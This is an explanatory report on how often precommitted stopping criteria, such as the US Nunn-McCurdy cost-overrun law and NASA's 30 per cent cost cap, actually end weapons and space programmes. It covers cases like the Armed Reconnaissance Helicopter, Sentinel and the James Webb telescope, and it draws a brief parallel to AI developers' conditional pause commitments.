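# Do Precommitted Stopping Criteria in Large State Technology Programmes Trigger?

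## What is a precommitted stopping criterion, and when has one triggered?

A precommitted stopping criterion is a condition, set in advance, that is supposed to end or suspend a programme when met. Governments attach such conditions to weapons, spacecraft, reactors and computer systems, mostly as a cost limit, a deadline, or a review that the project must pass to get more money. They set the condition early because the decision to stop gets harder with time. After a few years, contractors, jobs and careers depend on the programme, and the officials who must judge it are often the ones who approved it.

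Some AI developers have made similar promises, called conditional pause commitments, to halt the development or deployment of an AI system if a stated condition is met, for example if the system becomes dangerously capable before its safeguards are ready. These commitments are only a few years old. States have set stopping criteria for large technology programmes since the 1960s, so those programmes offer a much longer record of what organisations do when they reach a limit they set for themselves.

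### The parts of a criterion

A stopping criterion has five parts: the quantity measured, the limit on it, the person or office that measures it, the person or office that decides, and the default. A breach occurs when a programme crosses the limit, and the default is what happens if nobody then acts.

One rule for NASA, the US space agency, clearly contains all five elements. The quantity is a project's development cost. The limit is 30 per cent above the baseline, meaning the approved cost, schedule and performance against which later results are measured. NASA estimates the cost, and Congress decides whether the project continues. The default is to stop, since a project over the limit may not keep spending beyond a set period unless Congress reauthorises it. The rule appears in *NASA* (2026), one of the yearly reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal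 spending for Congress.

Changing any one part of the criterion changes which programmes trigger it. The main US law on weapons costs, for instance, uses cost per unit. On that measure, the cost of the Army's Excalibur artillery shell rose by nearly 200 per cent in 2010, after the Army had cut its order from 30,000 shells to 6,264. The programme's total cost had fallen by 36 per cent. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) also applied the law's percentages to research and development cost alone, and found nine programmes with no recorded breach that would have crossed the higher of the law's two limits.

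The default matters most when the people in charge would rather not decide. A programme that continues unless somebody stops it can go on without anyone making a decision, but one that ends by default continues only if a named official signs for it and takes responsibility. A decision to continue is a waiver if it is made with authority after the criterion has been met.

Criteria come in several forms, and not all of them can stop anything:

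- A review gate is a scheduled decision point that a programme must pass before it enters its next phase. Senior NASA officials must approve each major project at a series of "key decision points".
- A cost cap forbids spending beyond a stated sum or overrun, as NASA's 30 per cent rule does.
- A break clause is a contract term that lets a buyer withdraw if a stated condition is met. An air force might reserve the right to cancel its order if a new aircraft first flies more than a year late.
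- A sunset date ends a programme's legal authority or its funding on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it. A reactor research programme might run under a funding law that lapses after ten years.
- A duty merely to report obliges officials to tell somebody about an overrun and leaves it there. When NASA expects a project to run 15 per cent over its development cost, or six months late on a milestone, it owes two committees of Congress a report.

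Strictly speaking, a duty to report is not a stopping criterion, though people often count it as one. A reporting duty can later become a stopping criterion. The US weapons cost law began as a reporting duty in 1982, and Congress did not add a presumption of termination for the worst overruns until 2009.

### Six outcomes

People use the word "triggered" both for a programme that crossed a limit and for a programme that ended because it did. A finer scale avoids the confusion:

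1. Limit not reached. The programme stays inside its limit.
2. Limit moved before it was reached. Somebody raises the limit, or replaces the baseline beneath it, while the programme is still inside.
3. Reached and waived. A breach occurs and the programme continues much as before.
4. Reached and restructured. A breach occurs and the programme continues in a changed form, with fewer units, say, or less ambitious performance.
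5. Reached and stopped. A breach occurs and the programme ends because of it.
6. Stopped for another reason. The programme ends, with or without a breach behind it, and the criterion is not the cause.

An invented case shows how the outcomes differ. Suppose a government approves Alder, a network of 40 weather radars, with a baseline cost of €1,000 million. The criterion is that Alder stops if its forecast cost exceeds the baseline by more than 25 per cent, unless the minister signs a waiver. Costs rise every year. At the end of years 3 and 5, the ministry rebaselines the programme by replacing the baseline with the current forecast.

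| Year | Forecast (€m) | Baseline in force (€m) | Limit (€m) | Official overrun | Overrun on first baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 1,320 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 10% | 32% |
| 5 | 1,440 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 20% | 44% |
| 6 | 1,700 | 1,440 | 1,800 | 18% | 70% |

Alder finishes 70 per cent over its first estimate without a single breach on paper. Its outcome is "limit moved before it was reached".

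If the first baseline is left unchanged, the year 4 forecast of €1,320 million crosses the limit. The outcome is "reached and waived" if the minister signs the waiver and work continues, "reached and restructured" if the minister cuts the network to 28 radars and brings the forecast down to €1,050 million, and "reached and stopped" if the minister ends the contracts because of the overrun. If a new government cancels Alder in year 3 to save money, while the forecast is still under the limit, the programme has stopped for another reason. If the engineers had held the cost at €1,200 million to the end, the limit would not have been reached. Some histories need two entries. For example, if the minister waives the breach in year 4 and the programme is cancelled in a budget round in year 6, the criterion was waived and the programme stopped for another reason.

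Alder's arithmetic is realistic. The F/A-22 Raptor, a US fighter aircraft, had been rebaselined 14 times by April 2004. The Defense Department told Congress that the Raptor's unit cost had fallen by 0.33 per cent, but that figure covered only the four months since the latest baseline. Over the full 143 months, it had risen by 72 per cent, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005). Of the 81 weapons programmes that the department reported on in 2003, 49 had been rebaselined more than once.

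Rebaselining has honest uses too. If a customer asks for twice the capability, the old estimate is no longer a fair basis for judging the project. In a survey for GAO's *Information Technology* (2008), managers reported that about 48 per cent of major federal computing projects had been rebaselined at least once, and the reason they gave most often was a change in requirements, objectives or scope. However, a manager who had rebaselined a project to hide an overrun would be unlikely to report it.

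A 2006 rule change gives a rough measure of how much rebaselining had hidden. Congress ordered the Defense Department to measure weapons costs against the original baseline as well as the current one. In the first reports under the new rule, GAO counted 17 breaches, up from 7 the year before, and 13 of the 17 were measured against the original baseline. That count is probably too low, because Congress had in effect rebaselined the programmes with the largest overruns. Schwartz and O'Connor (2016), in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, point out that any programme already more than 50 per cent over its original baseline when the rule took effect got its current baseline as a new "original".

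### Out of how many?

The rate at which criteria stop programmes depends heavily on the denominator. For example, GAO counted 134 major US weapons programmes from 1997 to 2009. Of these, 47 had at least one breach and 18 had more than one, for a total of 74 breaches, 39 of them over the higher limit. After two of these 39, the department declined to certify the programme for continuation, and it ended. Those two cases are 1.5 per cent of all programmes, 4 per cent of programmes with a breach, 3 per cent of all breaches, and 5 per cent of breaches over the higher limit.

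The termination rate depends on whether one counts programmes, all breaches, or only the more serious breaches. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, reports four terminations among 37 programmes with breaches since 2007, citing a count by the Congressional Research Service. But Schwartz and O'Connor, who made that count, list 37 *breaches*, of which 24 were over the higher limit and so put a programme's survival in question. Four terminations are 11 per cent of all 37 breaches and 17 per cent of the 24 over the higher limit.

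All of these figures leave out programmes that went badly wrong without a recorded breach. Counting those programmes requires a definition of failure that is separate from the criterion. In *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process*, McNicol, Burns and Wu (2015) took every US weapons programme for which they could estimate growth in unit cost, adjusted for changes in the number bought. Unit cost had grown by at least 50 per cent in 50 programmes, and ten of those (20 per cent) were cancelled. This rate is uncertain because the records gave no usable cost figure for 28 other cancelled programmes. If all 28 had overrun that badly, the rate would be 38 out of 78, so the true rate is between 20 per cent and just under half, counting cancellations for any reason.

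The right denominator depends on the purpose. To judge whether a particular limit has force, the right denominator is the number of times that limit was breached. The share of all programmes stopped is of little use here, because a criterion is supposed to let healthy programmes continue. If the concern is continued spending on failing programmes, the right denominator is the number of failing programmes, including those whose failure was kept out of the records by rebaselining.

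Researchers cannot calculate a cancellation rate from cancelled projects alone. Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023), in *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*, examined 30 very large infrastructure projects that ended during construction. Their sample provides a good deal of evidence about why projects are cancelled, but it leaves out projects that had the same problems and survived.

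### After a breach, or because of it?

Besides the two programmes that failed certification, GAO names five more that had a breach and later ended, including the Comanche helicopter and a new presidential helicopter. The auditors could not tell whether the breaches caused those programmes to end. Counting all five as stops would raise the share of breaching programmes that the law ended from 4 per cent to 15 per cent, but most of that higher figure would rest on a guess about causes.

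There are reasons to be cautious about attributing cancellations to cost limits. McNicol and colleagues found that 14 of the 25 cancelled programmes with usable cost figures would not have breached even the law's lower limit, though the figures probably understate the overruns because they omit any growth after the last full cost report. The timing of cancellations also suggests causes other than cost limits. *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol, 2017) reports that the Pentagon and its overseers cancelled 58 major programmes between 1965 and 2016, 32 of them in 14 years when procurement budgets were shrinking.

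A criterion can still play a part when a budget cut ends a programme. McNicol separates the decision to shrink the whole portfolio from the choice of which programmes to drop, and performance can affect that choice. A breach may have no effect for years, then make a programme the first candidate for cancellation when money runs short. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues found that the projects they studied almost always ended through a combination of causes. The useful test is whether the programme would have ended at about the same time without the criterion. Nobody can observe this, but it helps to know whether the decision came soon after the breach, whether officials relied on the criterion in making it, and whether similar programmes with similar breaches survived.

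The official record can also hide a criterion's influence. McNicol and colleagues describe cases in which a military service cancels its own programme because it expects the Secretary of Defense's office or Congress to do so otherwise. If the service cancelled because it expected a breach, the criterion still led to the cancellation even though nobody enforced it, but the data will record the programme as "stopped for another reason".

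### Effects that leave no cancellation behind

A criterion might do most of its good before it is breached. Officials may not propose a weak project if they expect it to hit the limit, and managers may trim a troubled project early to stay within it. Dave McCurdy, one of the two legislators after whom the US weapons cost law is named, expected something similar. According to an account quoted by Schwartz and O'Connor, he assumed that the prospect of a bad reaction to the published figures would make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price.

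Officials and programme managers may act to keep a programme from breaching a limit. By 2011 the US military's Joint Staff had set up a "trip wire" review that began when some programmes were 10 per cent over their current baseline, well short of the legal limit. Officials told GAO that they thought the review could prevent serious breaches but that it was too early to know. *Complexity in an Unexpected Place*, an article in a US defence acquisition journal, notes that programme managers generally want to avoid breaches. Under one reporting system it discusses, a struggling programme could avoid a breach by dropping planned improvements, which may be a sensible way to save money.

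A programme can avoid a breach and still overrun, though. Schwartz and O'Connor report that some analysts complain that managers can take steps to keep a breach from being reported. This makes a fall in the number of breaches hard to interpret. Breaches in the US weapons portfolio fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015. Deterrence might explain the drop, but so might tighter budgets, better cost estimates, or fewer new programmes.

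The best evidence for an effect that cancellations don't reveal comes from an older reform. In 1964 Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, required his approval before major weapons programmes could pass a set milestone. In 1969 David Packard, the deputy secretary, rebuilt these review gates and insisted on more testing of critical technology before full development. *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) compared programmes from before and after. Average growth in unit cost fell from about 74 per cent to 37 per cent because extreme overruns became rarer. The cancellation rate did not fall, so a count of stopped programmes would have missed the improvement in costs.

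It is less clear how much of this reduction in cost growth was due to the gates. Packard also discouraged fixed-price contracts for development and abolished a type of contract that covered both development and production. McNicol credits that change alone with a substantial part of the reduction. He thinks tougher gates plausibly explain the rest, by forcing programmes to start from more realistic baselines. The many changes to acquisition policy from 1980 to 2009 brought no further significant reduction.

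## How often has the US cost-overrun law ended a weapons programme?

The Nunn-McCurdy Act, the US law on weapons cost overruns, has rarely ended a programme. Between 1997 and 2015, weapons programmes crossed the higher of its two limits about 53 times, and records show that the Defense Department refused to certify a programme after two of those breaches. On the broadest reading of the official records, eight programmes ended after some kind of breach, but federal auditors could not tell whether the breach was the reason in five cases.

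### How the law works

The Act covers the department's largest purchases. In mid-2025 that meant programmes expected to cost more than about $525 million in research and development, or about $3.1 billion in procurement, at 2020 prices. Those figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). For each programme, officials track two unit costs, with inflation removed:

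- Programme acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) ÷ number of units
- Procurement unit cost = procurement ÷ number of units

A breach occurs when either unit cost exceeds its current or original baseline by a set percentage. The current baseline is the latest approved estimate, and the original baseline was set when the programme entered full development.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
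|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

The procedure after that runs as follows:

1. Every quarter, the programme manager reports unit costs to the senior acquisition official of the Army, Navy or Air Force. A manager who has reason to think the programme has crossed a limit must report at once.
2. The acquisition official decides whether there is a breach. If there is, the department has 45 days to notify Congress. The notice must explain the increase and name the people responsible for managing the programme and controlling its cost.
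3. For a significant breach, nothing more is required. For a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and estimate what it would cost to finish the programme as planned, to finish it with relaxed requirements, or to buy something else. The Secretary must also work out how much money other programmes would lose.
4. The Secretary must then terminate the programme, unless he or she certifies it to Congress in writing within 60 days of the date when the programme's cost report is due.
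5. If the Secretary certifies the programme, it must be restructured to deal with the root cause. The Secretary also rescinds its latest milestone approval, which is the review gate that let it into its current phase. Until it passes that gate again, it can sign only the contracts needed for the restructuring.

Under the U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, the certification must state that:

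- continuing the programme is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost;
- the department's director of cost assessment has found the new unit cost estimates reasonable;
- the programme is a higher priority than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it; and
- its management is adequate to control unit cost.

None of these tests limits the cost. An estimate is "reasonable" if it is believable, however high, so a programme could double in cost and pass all five. The people who apply the tests also work for the department that wants the weapon. A programme can continue under Nunn-McCurdy with a letter from the Secretary, whereas a NASA project that is too far over its limit needs a vote of Congress.

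Until December 2025, the test on alternatives required them to provide acceptable capability "to meet the joint military requirement", a formal statement of what the armed forces need. Congress then removed that phrase, so a cheaper and less capable weapon might now count as an alternative, which would make certification harder. But the Secretary still decides what capability is acceptable.

### When a breach is a false alarm

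A smaller order raised the unit cost of the Excalibur shell, and cutting an order can put a programme in breach even when the weapon is getting cheaper. Schwartz and O'Connor cite the Small Diameter Bomb. The department planned to buy 24,000 bombs, then cut the order to 12,600 after reassessing how many it would use. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme acquisition unit cost rose by 17 per cent, which was a significant breach.

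The cause was the fixed costs, mainly development, which the department had already committed. The published figures imply that these came to about $166 million:

| | Original order | Reduced order |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 24,000 | 12,600 |
| Price per bomb | $24,000 | $23,000 |
| Share of fixed costs per bomb | about $6,900 | about $13,200 |
| Programme acquisition unit cost | about $30,900 | about $36,200 |
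| Total cost | about $742 million | about $456 million |

The programme counted as an overrun under the law even though the government was spending nearly 40 per cent less in total and each bomb cost less to buy. On the same figures, a cut to about 10,600 bombs would have been a critical breach and put the programme at risk of cancellation.

Congress partly fixed this in its defence law for 2012. A programme with a critical breach can now keep its milestone approval if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have grown by no more than 5 per cent over the current baseline or 10 per cent over the original. The change must also not be a response to rising costs, delays or technical problems. The Secretary still has to certify the programme.

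That second condition matters because many cuts in quantity are a response to trouble. GAO found that changes in quantity contributed to 41 of the 74 breaches from 1997 to 2009, and that programmes often cut quantities because costs have overrun. For example, the department blamed the 2009 breach in the Navy's DDG-1000 destroyer programme on a cut from ten ships to three and said that poor performance was not the cause. But the Navy had cut the order partly because it doubted it could afford the ships, and the design relied on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start, according to the root-cause analysis.

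The Army blamed the breach in its Apache Block III helicopter programme on the higher price of 56 newly built aircraft, which it had added to a programme for upgrading old ones. The Defense Department's cost assessors found that the programme would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft.

Managers can also change the quantity they order to stay under a limit. Schwartz and O'Connor cite a press report that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and that the programme manager said the aim was to avoid a critical breach. Cutting an order lowers the average cost only if the units dropped are more expensive than the rest. A unit-cost limit can therefore miss programmes in trouble as well as flag sound ones, so the number of breaches is only a rough guide to the number of programmes in trouble.

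### What changed in 2006 and 2009

The 2006 change made it much harder to avoid a breach by rebaselining, because cost growth was now also measured against the original baseline. An aircraft with an original baseline of $100 million and a current baseline of $130 million would have had a critical breach at $162.5 million under the old rule. Under the new one, it would have a critical breach at $150 million, only 15 per cent over its current baseline. According to the department, the change put 11 programmes into significant breach that had not been in breach.

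The law still has a gap, because the department may revise a programme's original baseline after a critical breach. A programme that survives the breach must then overrun the new baseline before the law applies to it again.

The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 is usually described as reversing the default, and on paper it did. It required the Secretary to terminate any programme with a critical breach unless the Secretary certified it. It also added the priority test, the root-cause analysis, and the duties to restructure the programme and rescind its milestone approval.

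The Defense Department already had to certify programmes before 2009. The first version of the law, passed for a single year, required the department to certify a programme within 60 days if its unit cost rose by more than 25 per cent. If the certification was late, the department could not commit more money to the programme unless the armed services committees of both houses agreed. Congress weakened that penalty in 1989 so that missing paperwork froze only the money for major contracts. The freeze ended once Congress had been in session for 30 days after receiving the paperwork.

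The reform changed the consequence of not signing from a freeze on funds to termination. The signatory stayed the same, and a signature was still enough for a programme to continue.

### Counting breaches and terminations

No single official count covers the whole life of the law, and the existing counts overlap. GAO's covers 1997 to 2009, and Schwartz and O'Connor's covers 2007 to 2015. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 paper covers the ten years from 2012 and reports 24 breaches, half of them critical. To avoid counting breaches twice, the table uses GAO's count only for the years before 2007 and subtracts Schwartz and O'Connor's figures for 2012–2015 from the Congressional Research Service's.

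| Years | All breaches | Critical breaches | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | 57 | 29 | GAO |
| 2007–2015 | 37 | 24 | Schwartz and O'Connor |
| 2016–2021 | 16 | 7 | Congressional Research Service, less the overlap |
| 1997–2021 | 110 | 60 | Sum |

The totals could be off by a few, since the department sometimes reclassifies a breach after reporting it. For example, GAO's count of critical breaches for 2009 differs by one from Schwartz and O'Connor's because the department upgraded the E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft's breach from significant to critical.

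The number of terminations is harder to establish. The most commonly cited figure is four, which the watchdog group POGO compared with 37 breaching programmes since 2007. The figure traces back to Schwartz and O'Connor, who list Navy Area Defense (a ship-based missile defence system), the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and the Joint Tactical Radio System's Ground Mobile Radios.

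Using the figure in this way has two problems. The first is that the department cancelled Navy Area Defense in December 2001, more than five years before the count of 37 breaches begins, so only three of the four terminations fall within the period it covers. Those three are 8 per cent of the 37 breaches and 12.5 per cent of the 24 critical ones.

The other problem is that Schwartz and O'Connor do not claim that the law ended all four programmes. They quote the department as saying that Navy Area Defense ended "in part" because of its breach, and say only that the VH-71 and the radios were terminated "following" a critical breach. GAO lists the VH-71 among the five programmes that may or may not have ended because of their breach.

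For 1997 to 2015, with 53 critical breaches, this gives three possible rates:

- The lowest counts only the two programmes that GAO says the department declined to certify, Navy Area Defense and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. That is 4 per cent.
- Counting all four of the programmes that Schwartz and O'Connor name gives 8 per cent.
- Adding the other four terminated programmes on GAO's list (the Comanche helicopter, the Land Warrior soldier equipment, a mini-submarine for Navy SEALs and an Army missile project) gives 15 per cent. This assumes that each of them had a critical breach, which GAO does not say.

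These are shares of breaches, but the shares of programmes are much the same. The 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 involved 23 programmes, because the Navy's Remote Minehunting System had two. Three of those programmes (13 per cent) ended.

The count is much less reliable after 2021. At least one more critical breach has occurred since then, by the Sentinel missile programme in 2024, bringing the total since 1997 to about 61. If no critical breach after 2015 ended a programme, the middle rate falls from 8 to 7 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because the newest official count lists breaches but not terminations.

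Counting is difficult partly because the reports behind these counts have become less regular. When GAO prepared its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, the latest full set of cost reports to Congress dated from December 2023. The department had issued no full set for fiscal year 2024, which officials attributed to the lack of the usual multi-year spending plan in the President's fiscal year 2025 budget request.

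Future counts will also cover fewer programmes. The defence law of December 2025 raised the cost levels that define a major programme, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The department is putting more of its money into a fast-track route for prototypes and early fielding, and this route may fall outside the Act. GAO counted 23 large programmes on it, with planned spending of at least $49 billion. A fall in the number of breaches after 2025 will therefore not by itself show that costs are under better control.

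### One programme that stopped and two that went on

The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter is the clearest case of the law working as a stopping criterion. The Army chose Bell Helicopter to build a new scout aircraft, assuming that Bell could speed up production by using an airframe it was also selling commercially. Those sales did not materialise. The programme had a significant breach in 2007, and in July 2008 the department notified Congress of a critical one.

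Soon afterwards John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, cancelled the programme in consultation with senior Army officials. Pete Geren, the Secretary of the Army, said that the cost and schedule on which the Army had awarded the contract were "no longer valid", and that the Army should find another way to meet the need. The stated grounds for the decision were therefore what the law measures. The decision was probably easier because the Army could still seek a different scout helicopter.

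The department declined to certify only one of the 18 programmes with repeat breaches in GAO's count, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter.

The Space Based Infrared System High, a set of satellites that detect missile launches, had four breaches between 1997 and 2009, more than any other programme, and continued after each one. GAO warned in 2003 that the programme had entered full development too early. The programme's plans relied on optimistic assumptions about how much existing software it could reuse, how productive its programmers would be, and how well anyone understood the requirements. The department later attributed the breaches to an inadequate baseline estimate.

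If the original estimate was never realistic, the overruns behind those four breaches mostly revealed what the satellites were always going to cost, and the department may have been right to keep paying for missile warning. But officials might not have approved the programme had they known its true cost. The law applied only after the department had committed itself, when it no longer faced the same choice as at the start.

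Sentinel, a new intercontinental ballistic missile meant to replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III, shows how the law works under the 2009 rules. It entered full development in September 2020, and in January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. The new cost estimate was $141 billion in 2020 dollars, 81 per cent more than the September 2020 estimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

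Sentinel would now end unless the Pentagon certified it. In July 2024 William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified that it met all five tests, but he also rescinded its approval for full development and told the Air Force to restructure it. The official announcement, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*, lists the tests almost word for word from the statute.

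The restructuring has been substantial. The Air Force now plans to build new silos instead of refitting 450 old ones. It argues in *Delivering deterrence* that this avoids the unpredictable costs and safety hazards of digging up old structures that are all different. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) describes the breach as a chance to fix basic problems with Sentinel's design tools, performance requirements and launch facilities.

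On 5 December 2026, 29 months after the certification, Sentinel had still not regained its approval, though *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported that day that it was close. The Air Force had expected the missile to enter service in 2029 and now expects the early 2030s, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). Reports differ on the date of the first test flight. In February, GAO gave it as March 2028, about four years late, while *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) put it in 2027 in September.

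Sentinel's cost is still unsettled. In July 2024 the department certified that its new estimates were reasonable. *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* (Defense One, 2026) reports that GAO called the actual costs uncertain in February 2026, and that officials said a new estimate would not be ready until the end of the year. An innocent explanation is that the Air Force redesigned the programme after the earlier estimate, but the department has still spent more than two years working out a new price for a programme it had already certified. Work also continued after Sentinel lost its milestone approval, and by September 2026 the Air Force had stacked a complete inert missile on a test pad in California.

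Sentinel's outcome so far is "reached and restructured". Termination was the default in law, but it was never likely for a programme like this. It is hard to imagine a Secretary refusing to certify Sentinel, because the department regards land-based nuclear missiles as essential and the existing ones are wearing out. GAO reports that the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III running until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

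### Did the 2009 change of default make a difference?

The records don't show that a larger share of critical breaches ended programmes after 2009, as we would expect if making termination the default had much force. Of the 33 critical breaches from 1997 to 2008, two (6 per cent) ended in a refusal to certify. Including the VH-71, whose breach dates from 2008, makes it three (9 per cent). Schwartz and O'Connor name only one termination among the 20 critical breaches from 2009 to 2015, the Ground Mobile Radios (5 per cent).

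Schwartz and O'Connor count the VH-71 as a termination under the new rule, because the programme ended after the rule took effect. Counting it that way gives two terminations out of 21 under the new rule, or 10 per cent, against 6 per cent before the rule. The apparent effect of the reform therefore depends on how one programme is classified. The other four terminations on GAO's list came before the end of 2009, so counting them would mostly raise the earlier rate.

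These numbers are too small to rule out an effect. Suppose the reform had doubled the chance that a critical breach ends a programme, from 6 to 12 per cent. The chance of seeing at most one termination in 20 breaches would still be more than one in four. The reform might also have ended programmes that these numbers don't include, if the military services cancelled weak ones early to avoid a fight over certification.

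The number of breaches fell after 2010, but Schwartz and O'Connor report that few analysts credit the Act itself for lower cost growth. The other explanations they list include tighter budgets, better estimates and unusually stable leadership in the Pentagon's acquisition office, which made it harder for the services to wait out a reform they disliked.

I think the evidence, like the arithmetic, makes a large effect on terminations unlikely and a small one possible. This is unsurprising given the law's design, because the new default takes effect only if the Secretary does nothing, and a Secretary with a major weapon at stake will not miss the deadline by accident.

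### The case for the law as a source of information

Defenders of the law can fairly object that terminations are the wrong thing to count, because the law was meant to inform Congress. When Nunn proposed the first version in 1981, he argued that the reports would never be needed if the department's estimates were anywhere near accurate, and that Congress ought to know if they were not. The Senate passed his amendment 94 to 0. In the defenders' view, a breach that leads to an honest new estimate and a better plan is a success, even if the programme continues.

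There is some evidence for this. The root-cause analyses have exposed problems that programme officials had explained away, as with the DDG-1000 and the Apache. Schwartz and O'Connor say that the Act gives Congress substantial insight into the cost of developing and buying weapons. Congress evidently valued that insight, because in 2010 it wrote very similar rules for major intelligence programmes.

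The duty to restructure may also have helped. Of the 23 programmes with a critical breach between 2007 and 2015, only the Remote Minehunting System had another in that period. This is weak evidence, because a programme gets new baselines after a critical breach, and several of these programmes had only a year or two to overrun them before the period ended.

The strongest objection to the disclosure argument is that the reports come too late. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in 1981 that they were like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". Later data partly support him. GAO found that nearly 40 per cent of breaches from 1997 to 2009 came after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to restructure a programme. From 2007 to 2015, 20 of 37 breaches came after that decision.

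The process has also become slower. In 1983, at most 97 days could pass between the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred and the Secretary's certification. By 2016 it could take 195 days, or 225 if the cost report had to wait for the President's budget. Some analysts told Congress that the process often spans two budget cycles, so legislators may approve another year's funding before they learn whether the department will certify the programme. The department replies that early warnings can be wrong and that it needs time to cut costs before it declares a breach.

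The law also leaves gaps in disclosure. It does not cover the cost of operating and supporting a weapon, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of the lifetime total. An overrun can also be hidden inside a larger programme. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 23 and 24 per cent since the 2008 budget, but neither ship counted as a separate programme, and the class as a whole had not breached. The Congressional Research Service also found that some breach reports filed between 2012 and 2022 gave technical reasons, while others gave no explanation beyond cost growth.

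## Have cost caps and break clauses stopped aircraft and space projects?

Cost limits ended two small NASA missions, in 2012 and 2024, although NASA has since revived the second. Another cost limit halted a third mission for 25 days in 2006. The James Webb Space Telescope and the A400M, a European military transport aircraft, also crossed limits that could have ended them, but both went ahead. Their large size is probably part of the reason, but their limits were also weaker than they looked. Congress could lift Webb's limit with an ordinary spending bill, and the A400M's buyers could cancel the whole contract only if all seven governments agreed.

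### How NASA's rules are supposed to stop a project

A NASA project starts with formulation, when engineers design the spacecraft, and moves on to implementation, when they build, launch and operate it. NASA divides the two stages into six phases, A to F, with a key decision point before each. The most important is key decision point C, at the end of formulation, when senior officials decide whether to build the spacecraft and NASA sets the project's cost and schedule baseline.

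NASA's associate administrator makes the decision for projects that cost more than $2 billion, and the head of the relevant directorate, such as science, makes it for most others. According to GAO, the project manager works to a budget smaller than the baseline, and headquarters can hold additional reserves, so a project can overrun its manager's budget without breaching the baseline.

Congress added the 15 and 30 per cent limits in 2005. They apply to projects with a lifetime cost above $250 million, and the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* sets out the procedure:

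1. A project's responsible official must warn NASA's Administrator as soon as there is good reason to expect a 15 per cent overrun or a six-month delay. A written explanation must follow within 30 days.
2. The Administrator passes the explanation to Congress and has 30 days to decide whether the forecast is right. If it is, a full report must reach two committees within another 15 days.
3. If NASA wants to continue, it has six months to work out what the project would cost as planned, what it would cost with corrections, and what the alternatives are.
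4. If the Administrator finds that the overrun will exceed 30 per cent, NASA has 18 months from the report to get a new authorisation from Congress. After that it may pay only to close the project down.
5. If Congress authorises the project again, NASA must submit a new baseline within 90 days.

NASA can therefore go on spending for about 20 months after the first warning.

The rule is weaker than it sounds because any appropriation for the specific project, passed after NASA's report, counts as a reauthorisation. Congress funds NASA every year, and an 18-month period always includes the start of at least one financial year, so legislators can save a project by funding it as usual, without debating the overrun. NASA's rule also sets no test for continuing a project, whereas the Nunn-McCurdy Act sets five.

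The rule also doesn't cover cost growth before key decision point C, because there is no baseline yet. Webb's cost grew fastest in this period. The National Academy of Sciences estimated a total cost of $1 billion when it endorsed the telescope in 2001, and NASA's first formal baseline, in the 2009 financial year, was $4.964 billion.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the projects that crossed the 30 per cent line and what became of them. At least four have done so:

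- Webb crossed it around 2011, and Congress let it continue.
- ICESat-2, a satellite that measures the height of ice sheets, crossed it by 2014. NASA rebaselined the project and launched the satellite in 2018.
- The Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, crossed it in about 2020. Congress went on funding the rocket, which first flew in 2022.
- VIPER, a rover built to look for ice on the Moon, crossed it in 2024, and NASA cancelled it.

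These are only the better-known cases, so one stop in four is not a reliable rate. GAO put NASA's total cost overrun for projects in development at nearly $4.7 billion in 2026. Almost three-quarters of that came from the Orion crew capsule, which carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb came closest to cancellation in 2011, before it had its own cost cap. An independent review had concluded in October 2010 that NASA could not meet the telescope's baseline, and in July 2011 the House Committee on Appropriations recommended cancelling it. NASA responded with a new plan, with a lifetime cost of $8.835 billion and a launch in the 2018 financial year.

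Congress accepted the plan that November but capped the cost of formulation and development at $8 billion. The cap followed the procedure of the 30 per cent rule but allowed no margin. If NASA forecast any cost above $8 billion, it had to notify Congress, and the 18-month period would begin.

The project kept to its new budget and schedule for about six years. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, then made a series of mistakes during final assembly and testing. Technicians cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent, and the repairs took nine months. More than 70 fasteners fell off the sunshield in a test that simulated the launch.

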